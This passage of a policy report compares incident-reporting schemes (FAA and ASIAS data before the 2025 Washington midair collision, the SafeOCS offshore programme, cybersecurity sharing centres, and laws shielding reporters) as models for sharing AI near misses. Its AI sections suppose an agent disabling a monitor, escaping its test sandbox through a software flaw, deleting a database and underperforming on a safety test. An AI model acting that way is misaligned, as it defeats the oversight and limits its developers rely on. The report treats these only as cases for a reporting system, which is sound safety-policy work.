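A pass within a mile may be safe if one pilot can see the other aircraft, and the radar data do not record whether one could. A stricter definition, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, cuts the 15,214 passes to 85. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", and Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates had conflicted. But any of these definitions would have given the FAA a number to track.

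Some of the evidence was hard to notice without looking for it. The 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 that mentioned the airport, or about one in 190. ASIAS produced its count of close passes in the days and weeks after the crash, once investigators needed it.

#### Gaps in what the organisations collected

The airlines' recorders were weakest at the altitude where the aircraft collided. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. During descent, the system suppresses these orders below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alarms near the runway. It still gives traffic advisories there, but about half of the airliners using Washington National did not save them for the airlines' analysts.

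ASIAS had identified some collision risk from resolution advisories near bridges upriver and downriver of the airport, but it had no such alerts from close to the runway. The airport's overall rate of 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights was below the national average of 21.7 and ranked 114th of 257 airports, so anyone using that benchmark to choose an airport for closer study would probably have chosen a different one first.

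The Army had much less information. It did not belong to ASIAS, had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and had received no near-miss reports from its pilots about the area. FAA radar data for the 13 months before the crash cover 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 that includes the crash site. The helicopter exceeded the altitude limit at least once in 260 of them.

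Reporting at the control tower was also incomplete. A retired FAA safety specialist told investigators that aircraft often came closer together than the required separation, that most of these incidents went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". Radar data still filled in much of what the recorders and reports missed.

#### Who could have looked

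PSA belonged to ASIAS and checked its data every month, but the data took three to six months to appear. The airline had no access to the FAA's radar counts, and it told investigators it had not identified a heightened risk of colliding with helicopters at the airport. More access might have helped. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they were setting off alerts in airliners, and Homendy reports that one changed its procedures after finding out.

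Aviation Week's *Your Next Accident May Be Hiding In Your Data* attributes part of the problem to data scattered across separate sources. That explains PSA's position better than the FAA's. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had both sets of radar data, the controllers' reports and at least limited access to the pilots' reports. ASIAS could use most of the same material, including the radar data with the 15,214 passes, but was not actively monitoring those data. Both organisations could have started counting the passes without anyone's permission.

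#### What the FAA did with the warnings

The FAA's risk-scoring system flagged 874 encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the crash. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, they focused on whether anyone had broken the rules and did not normally look up voluntary reports. The rules let a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner take responsibility for avoiding it, so a helicopter could come alarmingly close to an airliner without its crew breaking any rules. In 2022 the FAA added a review to look for patterns across encounters, but suspended it for revision after three months.

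Controllers had noticed the pattern themselves. A working group formed at the tower after the 2013 near miss and proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and the group's members recalled getting no explanation from senior managers. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

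The main failure was in how the FAA responded to the evidence it had. Better recorders would have added to that evidence, and wider access would have helped PSA and the Army protect themselves, but only the FAA could move the route. It removed that part of Route 4 from the charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the crash. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor.

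ASIAS bears some responsibility, because it could have asked the question and did not. Its design made this omission more likely, since it looks for hazards across the whole system and does not evaluate individual events. A dangerous crossing at one airport therefore competes for attention with problems that affect every airline. ASIAS can deal with a local problem when somebody takes it up. In 2022 its analysis helped persuade the FAA and the industry to adopt an angled approach to one of two parallel runways at Denver, to keep arriving aircraft farther apart, though by ASIAS's own account the effort took a decade.

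The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in one. Prompt notice might not have reached the Army, because the other aircraft often can't be identified. Ground receivers picked up 366 resolution advisories near the airport over two years, and analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. In 56 of those, it was a helicopter, nearly always a police or medical one, although the military flew 79% of the helicopter traffic on the nearby routes. A public database would have been more useful to the Army, if somebody there had consulted it. The FAA could build one from its own radar data, without publishing anything that an airline had sent to MITRE in confidence.

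## A statistical agency as steward of offshore drilling data

The law protects what oil companies report to SafeOCS, the American scheme for offshore drilling, and anyone who leaks it can go to prison. Airlines rely instead on a contract to stop MITRE from passing their data to the FAA. According to SafeOCS, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore safety, sponsors the scheme, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) runs it independently. BTS is in a different government department and mostly produces statistics on subjects such as aviation and freight. It cannot fine an oil company, and it may not tell BSEE what any particular company reported.

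### From near misses to failed equipment

In April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. In response, the government broke up the agency that had both leased the seabed to oil companies and policed their safety, and created BSEE to take over the safety work.

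The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) lists zero to nine losses of well control a year in American waters from 2009 to 2021. Injuries are far more common, but the Academies warn that injury rates do not predict major accidents.

In August 2013, BSEE and BTS agreed to develop SafeOCS, a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses, which opened in 2015. They added equipment failures in October 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. BSEE's rules require companies to report these failures, so SafeOCS now combines two compulsory programmes for equipment failures with the voluntary one for near misses.

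| Programme | What companies report | Duty to report | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well control equipment | Failures of blowout preventers and related equipment | Compulsory | Annual reports and a monthly dashboard |
| Safety and pollution prevention equipment | Failures of valves that shut off producing wells | Compulsory | Annual reports and a monthly dashboard |
| Industry Safety Data | Near misses, accidents and other hazards | Voluntary | A pilot report and a dashboard last updated in April 2023 |

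A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves and seals on top of a well, which the crew can close if oil or gas surges upward. It spends most of its time on standby, so a fault can go unnoticed until a test or an emergency. Operators, the companies in charge of the wells, must report a failed part even if a backup took over, so most of these reports describe precursors to accidents.

The voluntary programme began as a pilot with nine companies, which a SafeOCS presentation lists as six operators, two drilling companies and one service company. They supplied records from 2014 to 2017 of near misses and of occasions when somebody stopped a job for safety reasons. Each company kept its records in its own format, and *JPT*, a petroleum engineering magazine, notes that the companies did not have to reformat them. BTS translated the records into a common database, which reduced the risk that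 different labels would hide the same problem, as they did in the air traffic databases.

To join, a company now signs an agreement with BTS and uploads its data. According to SafeOCS's *About ISD*, BTS then looks for duplicates, because a company, a worker and BSEE may all have reported the same event.

### What the law protects

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018, protects the data that federal agencies gather for statistics. People and businesses are more likely to answer a survey honestly if officials cannot use the answers against them, and the same is true of an oil company reporting a faulty valve. The act is not specific to oil, so a statistical agency could offer the same protection to AI developers.

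An agency that collects information under a CIPSEA pledge may use it only for statistical purposes, which essentially means describing groups. Without the contributor's consent, it cannot disclose identifiable data for regulation, law enforcement or any other use that affects that contributor. The act also exempts the data from Freedom of Information requests. An employee or contractor who wilfully leaks identifiable data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

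BTS's governing statute also makes identifiable reports immune from legal process, so a court cannot order BTS to hand one over, and nobody can use one as evidence without consent. The immunity extends to the copy the company keeps. According to SafeOCS, the pilot companies were satisfied with the legal protection once each had also signed a memorandum with BTS.

CIPSEA protects only what a company submits directly to SafeOCS, so a court or regulator can still ask for the maintenance logs, emails and internal investigations behind the report. The protection does not extend to copies the company sends elsewhere, and BSEE's rules require operators to send their reports on well control equipment to the manufacturer as well.

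Operators also send BSEE a weekly account of the work on each well, which BTS uses to find failures that nobody reported to SafeOCS. If BSEE learns of a violation from these accounts, CIPSEA does not reduce the penalty. SafeOCS has no equivalent of the penalty waiver for pilots who report to NASA. It can offer companies only confidentiality, which makes reporting safer but gives them little reason to volunteer.

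### How many companies take part

In July 2018 Scott Angelle, then the director of BSEE, said that the programme's participation rate had risen from 3% to 59%. He was probably describing the voluntary programme, perhaps by its share of production, because his figure does not match the main counts for compulsory reports on well control equipment in 2017, which came from 72% of active operators and 76% of rigs. The pilot included only nine companies, while BSEE (2023) received compulsory performance data for 2022 from 47 companies, which accounted for all offshore production.

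Federal approval for the voluntary programme's form appears to have lapsed for about 15 months. OMB.report, a site that tracks federal approvals to collect information, lists the form as expiring in November 2021 and being reinstated in March 2023. BTS last updated the public SafeOCS dashboard on 6 April 2023. According to a notice there, BTS has paused updates and is seeking new participants, to make it harder for readers to identify the companies behind the data. The dashboard already hid any count below five, a common way of protecting small groups, but this was evidently not enough to protect the companies' identities.

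A pool this small may stay small because BTS needs more members before it can publish safely, but a company considering membership can't see what it would gain until BTS publishes.

Offshore companies do share some incident data through the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body that has collected reports from its members since 2013. The National Academies calculate that these members accounted for about 60% of the hours worked offshore in 2019 and more than two-thirds in 2020. Companies may find it easier to report to their own organisation than to a government agency, even one bound by a strict confidentiality law. But the Center's figures cover only what its members chose to report, and the Academies concluded that data sharing across the industry was still incomplete.

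Compulsory reporting has produced much more data, although not every operator reports each year. In 2017, 18 of 25 active operators reported 1,129 failures of well control equipment. In 2023, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023), 9 of 22 reported 337. An operator without failures has nothing to report, and most of those that never report are small. Operators that reported at least one failure between 2017 and 2023 carried out 94% of the drilling and other well work in that period.

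The reports are also spread very unevenly among operators. In 2017, four operators submitted 82% of them while drilling only 33% of the new wells. These four may have had more complicated or less reliable equipment, or they may have reported more conscientiously. BTS considers both explanations for two operators that did about the same amount of work from 2017 to 2023 but reported very different numbers of failures.

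BTS can check part of the record against the weekly accounts. If a blowout preventer fails badly enough, the crew has to take it off the well for repair, which is known as a stack pull. Stack pulls interrupt work, so they tend to appear in the weekly accounts. The law required operators to report every stack pull, but BTS found 51 from 2019 to 2023 that they had not reported to SafeOCS, a third of the 153 it counts since 2017.

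Confidentiality probably makes this duty harder to enforce. BSEE has the weekly accounts but cannot check them against the SafeOCS reports to see who failed to report. BTS can make that comparison but cannot give BSEE the names.

### Whether the fall in reports means safer equipment

BTS interprets the decline in reports as better performance overall. It measures activity in "BOP days", roughly the days on which a rig's blowout preventer was in use or under maintenance, with extra weight for rigs that have two. Operators reported 20.6 failures per 1,000 BOP days in 2023, compared with 48.9 for 2017 to 2023.

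Separating the failures by how they came to light makes that interpretation less certain. The rates below are calculated from BTS's totals.

| Measure | 2017–2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found during maintenance, inspection and testing, per 1,000 days of such work | 105 | 34 | −67% |
| Failures during operation, per 1,000 days of operation | 12.6 | 8.6 | −31% |
| Stack pulls from the seabed, per 100 successful deployments | 4.3 | 4.3 | None |

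Reported failures found during maintenance fell most steeply. A crew can replace a worn part before the equipment goes back into use, and few outsiders would know if the operator never reported it. Stack pulls from the seabed, which BTS can check against the weekly accounts, did not fall.

There were only seven of these stack pulls in 2023, so chance could hide a modest improvement. Seven or more would still occur in about one year in four if the true rate had fallen by 31%, but in only about one year in a hundred if it had fallen by 67%. So the most serious failures almost certainly did not decline as fast as the reports from maintenance. Better maintenance might have eliminated many minor faults without affecting the serious ones, but operators might also have stopped reporting some minor faults, and which happened can't be determined from SafeOCS's data.

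### Getting from a report to a repair

The SafeOCS project that could most directly improve equipment is a study of subsurface safety valves, which BTS completed in December 2025. These valves sit inside a well and control the flow of oil and gas in an emergency. BTS examined valve failures from 2017 to 2024 to see how design, maintenance and operating conditions affected them as companies drilled in deeper water.

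Manufacturers sell many models of these valves, and a single model may fail too rarely to show a pattern. With the manufacturers' help, BTS grouped models that shared important design features so analysts could look for trends across brands. A single manufacturer or oil company would have struggled to do this with only its own records. When SafeOCS announced the study, it described better design and maintenance as an aim but did not name a valve or procedure that anyone had changed.

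SafeOCS may also get little credit for repairs that do happen. Operators send reports on well control equipment to the manufacturer as well, which can then redesign a faulty part without waiting for BTS. This is good for safety, but it makes it hard to tell how much the pooled data contribute.

Many reports also lack the detail an engineer would need. Wear and tear is the recorded cause of 46% of failures in seabed systems since 2017, which gives a manufacturer little idea of what to change. BTS's specialists read the reports and ask operators for clarification, but they do not examine the equipment or interview the crews. BTS expected a root-cause investigation after every stack pull, but in 2017 companies sent only 12 of the 18 components involved ashore for the manufacturer or another outside body to analyse.

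Other operators have even less information, because the annual report identifies companies only by number. If one of two equally busy operators reports far fewer failures, it may have found a better way to maintain its equipment, but its competitors don't know which company to ask. ASIAS partly avoids this problem with closed conferences where airlines can discuss their own incidents. BTS sets up temporary working groups on particular topics, but these are a poor substitute for regular meetings.

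The detailed analysis also arrives late. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* includes a study from January 2026, but the latest annual reports it lists on offshore equipment cover 2023. The monthly dashboards give companies and the public more recent figures on both kinds of compulsory report, though these counts can't replace an explanation of why the parts failed.

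### SafeOCS in 2026

SafeOCS was still operating in 2026. In May its staff promoted the valve study at an offshore industry conference in Houston. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) had also begun renewing federal approval for all three programmes. Its notice for the two compulsory ones, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited public comments until 26 June, and BTS set the same deadline for the voluntary one.

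Meanwhile, both agencies behind SafeOCS were changing. BTS had an acting director and was reviewing all its products. In its request for public comments (Federal Register, 2026), BTS asked which data people used and what was missing, but did not mention SafeOCS.

On 10 July the Interior Secretary signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order merging BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed to energy companies. The merger largely reverses the separation that followed Deepwater Horizon. According to the order, the disaster resulted mainly from failures by companies, and the two bureaus duplicated each other's work. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could harm safety oversight.

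The merger does not weaken CIPSEA's protections. BTS is still in another department, and the new agency has no more right than BSEE had to see who reported a failure. That separation matters more now that SafeOCS's sponsor also has an interest in leasing.

However, the law does not protect SafeOCS's budget. The combined agency faces cuts to its staff and funding in the 2027 budget, according to Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. The order does not mention SafeOCS or set aside money for it, though it transfers BSEE's obligations to the new agency and keeps the bureau's regulations in force. Operators therefore still have to report equipment failures, and someone has to receive those reports. No regulation requires anyone to report near misses to the voluntary programme, so it would be the easiest of the three to cut.

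## Cybersecurity sharing centres and their extension to AI

American banks have been warning one another about hackers since 1999, when they set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) with the government's encouragement. An ISAC lets members of one sector exchange information about security threats. Hospitals, water companies and state governments have their own. In July 2025 the US government announced plans for an AI-ISAC, and a year later it launched two other schemes that AI developers could use. All three deal mainly with attacks and software flaws, so they would only partly cover near misses inside an AI company.

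### How a warning travels

FS-ISAC is a non-profit whose members pay fees according to their size. It reports that its members work in more than 75 countries and hold about $100 trillion in assets.

Suppose an employee at one bank receives an email with an attachment that would let a hacker into the bank's computers. The bank sends FS-ISAC the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the attachment and a short account of what happened. The bank can ask FS-ISAC to hide its name from the other members. A staff analyst checks the submission, compares it with other banks' reports and issues an alert. A second bank can then block the same email before anyone opens it.

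The second bank's security software can often act on the alert without anyone reading it. A standard format called STIX puts each item, such as a web address or a file's fingerprint, in its own labelled field, and a companion standard called TAXII delivers it. The software can then load the address and block it within minutes.

Automated sharing works for threats that a computer can recognise from a short string of characters, but few near misses at an AI developer would come in that form. If an AI agent switched off a monitoring tool during a test, other developers would want to know how the tool worked, what task the agent had, and how the staff noticed. One engineer would have to write that account and another would have to read it. A steward for AI near misses would therefore need people like NASA's analysts more than an automated feed.

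Senders use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to limit how far an alert may go.

| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
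| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The last label is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, put this label on its bulletin about a new federal programme, *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026).

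The labels are a convention with no technical enforcement, so a recipient can forward an AMBER alert to a journalist, although this breaks the rules and may lose them the sender's trust. Banks can tolerate this because most alerts soon become outdated as attackers change their addresses. A method for getting dangerous instructions out of an AI model might work for much longer, and on several companies' models.

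### Reporting an attacker and reporting yourself

The success of ISACs is weak evidence that AI companies would report near misses. A bank that reports a malicious email reveals only that criminals targeted it, as they do all banks. It also has a selfish reason to share, since its rivals may spot the next attack first and be able to warn it. But an AI developer that reports its own agent switching off a monitor admits to a fault in its product and perhaps in its supervision.

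Security teams are warier of sharing information when the fault may be their own company's. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American software company. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what they had told investors, and dropped the case in 2025. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, cites SolarWinds in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* as an example of the risk a company takes when it decides whether and when to share. He wants legal protection for companies that report themselves.

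### Who contributes and who pays

Many organisations that join a sharing scheme receive information but share none. The Department of Homeland Security set up an automated exchange for machine-readable alerts, separate from the ISACs. In June 2018, Nextgov reported that about 190 companies and other non-federal bodies were receiving alerts from the exchange, but only six were sending any.

Some of the members of such a scheme that don't submit reports have little to offer. In a 2024 survey cited in StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80% of respondents from local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A town with one security employee will rarely discover an attack before a large bank does, and protecting such towns is one reason to share.

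Members that read reports without submitting any would do more damage in an AI sharing centre than in a cybersecurity one. If six developers had equally many near misses and one of them reported none, the pool would lose a sixth of its evidence, possibly including the only report of a problem the other five were about to face. The airlines' rule, under which a company that contributes no data gets no benchmarks, would suit AI developers better than it would suit towns.

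Small members also struggle to pay. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for state and local governments. CISA supported it through a cooperative agreement until 2025, when CISA ended the agreement and switched to offering governments grants, free tools and direct help. The Center warned that cuts to MS-ISAC's funding would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. CISA's new model may replace some of the lost services, but the help now comes from a federal agency rather than an independent body.

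AI developers could easily pay for a centre themselves, so it would not have to depend on a federal budget. But a centre with only six paying members could lose a sixth of its income if it annoyed one of them. ISAC hosts are also starting to work with AI companies. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and fix security flaws. If the Center ever offered to hold near-miss reports, OpenAI's rivals would probably ask about that partnership.

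### Where one AI near miss could go

Suppose an AI agent under test finds a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolates it from the internet. It uses the flaw to get out, and the developer's staff stop it before it reaches another company's computers. The developer wants to warn its competitors and has three federal schemes to consider.

| Scheme | What it collects | Who runs it | What it could take from this near miss |
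|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Information on threats to AI security | Not yet settled; Homeland Security leads the planning | Perhaps all of it, depending on how the founders define a threat |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | The Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | The flaw, but not an account of the agent's behaviour |
| ANCHOR-CI | No regular reports; its councils discuss threats and give advice | CISA | A discussion, if the developer had a seat on a council |

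### The planned AI-ISAC

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook explaining how its partners could voluntarily report security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what it would do with the information. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to set up an AI-ISAC that would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. Every earlier ISAC had been organised around a sector, such as finance or water, rather than a technology.

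Cybersecurity Dive expects the centre to help companies exchange information about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. The escaped agent might count as an AI model vulnerability. But security teams usually think of a threat as a person or group trying to do harm, and nobody attacked this developer; its own product escaped during a test. The AI-ISAC could cover such events only if its founders decided that a model can itself be the threat.

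Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, raises a related doubt in CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A phishing email written with AI may be just another phishing email, in which case existing channels could probably handle it. This is a reasonable argument against a new centre for AI-assisted attacks, but a much weaker one against a centre for near misses inside AI companies, which existing ISACs do not collect.

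The plan has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid copying what private companies already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already has a sharing arrangement. The centre does not appear to have launched since.

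CISA's role in AI has become less clear. A report described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) urged the government to treat AI as a critical sector, like energy or banking, with CISA in charge. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that by November the White House had set up an AI task force without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Those reports would come from victims of attacks, so they would not include what AI developers had seen in their own tests.

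### Gold Eagle

While the AI-ISAC stalled, the government set up a clearinghouse for software flaws in six weeks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order directing the Treasury to form one "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

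AI models now find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, and several teams may waste time on the same flaw. Gold Eagle checks whether a reported flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. As Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, qualifying reports then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes. Anyone may report a flaw through VINCE.

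In the example, the developer could report the flaw in its isolation software to Gold Eagle. Rivals running the same software could then patch it before their own agents found the same way out. But they would not learn that an agent had gone looking for a way out, what in its training might have led it to do so, or why the monitoring was slow to detect this. Gold Eagle isn't set up to take that information. It also doesn't take reports of active security incidents, which should go through the existing channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley.

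AI developers have good reasons to take part in Gold Eagle that would not apply to reporting near misses. When a developer's model finds a flaw in another company's web browser, reporting it advertises the model's skill and leaves the other company to fix the flaw. Anthropic has said it will participate, though the government had not named the participants when it launched the scheme. Even if every AI developer joined, that would not show they were willing to report their own failures.

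Companies with flaws of their own have more to worry about. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury is an awkward steward for banks because it contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of them. American pilots refused to send their reports to the FAA for much the same reason.

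AI developers have their own recent reason to be careful about what they tell the government. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* recounts that in June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline over security concerns, then relaxed the order a few weeks later. A developer that reported an escaped agent to the same government would have to consider the risk of a similar order.

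The legal protection is also temporary. Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and a White House official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed. The law's protections run until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them (DiMolfetta, 2026: *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

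Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that the government also had not explained at launch how long participants would keep a flaw among themselves, or whether a software company would have to promise to fix it. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold the scheme, though they saw some value in help with deciding what to patch first. Cybersecurity Dive describes two private competitors to the scheme, Akrites and Athena, which coordinate work on flaws in open-source software. Anthropic and Microsoft support Akrites, so some AI developers already cooperate on flaws in other people's software without a government steward.

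### ANCHOR-CI

The third scheme, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), let companies and federal agencies discuss security in private meetings from 2006. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that several industry representatives later said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. They were lobbying for a replacement at the time, so they had an interest in saying this, but their account fits what happened in aviation when the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity.

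Homeland Security set up the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), in July 2026 for a renewable two-year term. CISA manages it and approves the members of its councils. Some councils serve a single sector, while others deal with links between sectors, serve industries that span several sectors, or cover a region.

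ANCHOR-CI lacks the protection that companies valued most in CIPAC. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that CIPAC let executives discuss incidents in a group without exposing themselves to regulators or competition law. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, says the government has to address these legal risks if it wants companies to talk about sensitive incidents. An official at the water sector's ISAC was also concerned about the two-year term.

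The meetings can still be private. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that Homeland Security exempted ANCHOR-CI from the law that opens federal advisory committees to the public. This keeps out journalists, but an AI developer describing a near miss may worry more about who can attend. The government's notice lists law enforcement and intelligence officials among those who may.

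AI developers could ask for a council of their own, since their industry spans many sectors. The council would give them a place to discuss the escaped agent, but it would not provide a steward, so the developer would itself have to tell its competitors and the government what happened.

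## Legal protection, penalties and competition law

An AI developer whose agent broke out of a test could tell its competitors through a steward instead of a government council, but it would still face four legal risks. A journalist might request the report from a public agency. The victim of a later escape might demand it in a lawsuit to prove that the developer knew of the danger. A regulator might fine the developer for what the report described. A customer might sue every company in the scheme, arguing that rivals who exchange information about their products are running a cartel. Different laws govern these risks, and protection against one often does not cover the others.

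### Four separate protections

The Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws do not usually apply to a private steward such as MITRE, though the state laws can apply to public universities. Once an agency has a copy of a report, the agency can withhold that report from the public only under a legal exemption. The act exempts confidential business information, and Congress can add specific exemptions, as it did for the statistical agency that runs SafeOCS. A company and an agency cannot create a new exemption by contract.

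A privilege lets its holder refuse to produce a document in court. Legislatures create most privileges and judges create a few. Two companies can agree to keep a report secret, but their agreement does not bind an injured person who never signed it, and a court can order either company to hand the report over. Without a statute, courts have disagreed about whether airlines' internal safety reports are privileged. A federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for American Airlines' reports after one of its jets crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one for Comair's after a 2006 crash at Lexington. A steward can destroy its own copies of reports, as NASA does, but a developer that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the records it holds.

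Only the regulator or legislature that controls a penalty can waive it. The FAA's waiver for pilots, for example, does not stop a passenger from suing. An AI developer would need waivers from several authorities. California has sued OpenAI and the European Commission is preparing to investigate it, and a promise from an American federal agency would not bind either of them. A steward can promise by contract not to pass reports to regulators, but it cannot stop them from acting on what they learn elsewhere. A contract also cannot silence the developer's staff, since California law protects certain employees who tell the authorities about catastrophic risks.

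Congress can exempt an activity from competition law, but the two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can only announce how they intend to use their own powers. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A contract may increase the legal risk, because the law prohibits agreements that restrain competition and a contract is evidence of an agreement.

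| Arrangement | Public-records requests | Use in court | Regulatory penalties | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' contracts with MITRE | Safe while the FAA has no copy | No privilege | No waiver | No exemption |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempts what companies share with government | Bars lawsuits over the act of sharing | Limits how regulators use shared information | Exempts sharing of threat information |
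| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Exempts privileged reports | Privilege, with narrow exceptions | Regulators generally cannot use the report but can act on other evidence | No exemption |
| California's frontier AI law | Exempts incident reports | No privilege | No waiver | No exemption |

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, on which Gold Eagle depends, offers some protection in all four columns. It covers companies that share with one another as well as with the government, so a non-profit steward could use it. But it protects only "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and Congress wrote it with attackers in mind.

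The act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security of a system or its data. That wording does not require a human to make the effort. If an agent exploits a flaw to escape its test environment, the flaw is a security vulnerability and the escape is a method of defeating a security control. The act lists both as indicators, so a lawyer could make a good case that it protects reports of them.

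The case is weaker if an agent deletes a company's database with a password that staff gave it, because a court would have to decide whether the deletion was unauthorised. There is little case if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, because that does not attack a computer system. Even for the escape, the act protects only the information needed to describe or identify the threat. That includes how the agent got out, but probably not the training details that might explain why it tried.

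Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, now runs an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argues that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI but that Congress should update them. His example is the distillation attack, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Distillation also involves an attacker, so an update along these lines could still leave out a model that misbehaves by itself.

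The act's long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reports that the law has lapsed a handful of times in two years, and that a House bill introduced on 8 December would extend it again while funding the government until 19 March. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to restrict government pressure on social media companies. Democrats take control of the committee next year, and Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead it, has co-sponsored a bill to extend the act through fiscal 2035.

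If the act lapses, information that companies shared beforehand stays protected, but anything they share during the gap is unprotected unless Congress restores protection retroactively. Each time the act lapsed, a steward relying on it would have to stop taking reports or warn contributors. Daniel has not seen much change among organisations that already share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting, a concern that would apply to a new steward for AI near misses.

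### What happened to the hospitals' privilege

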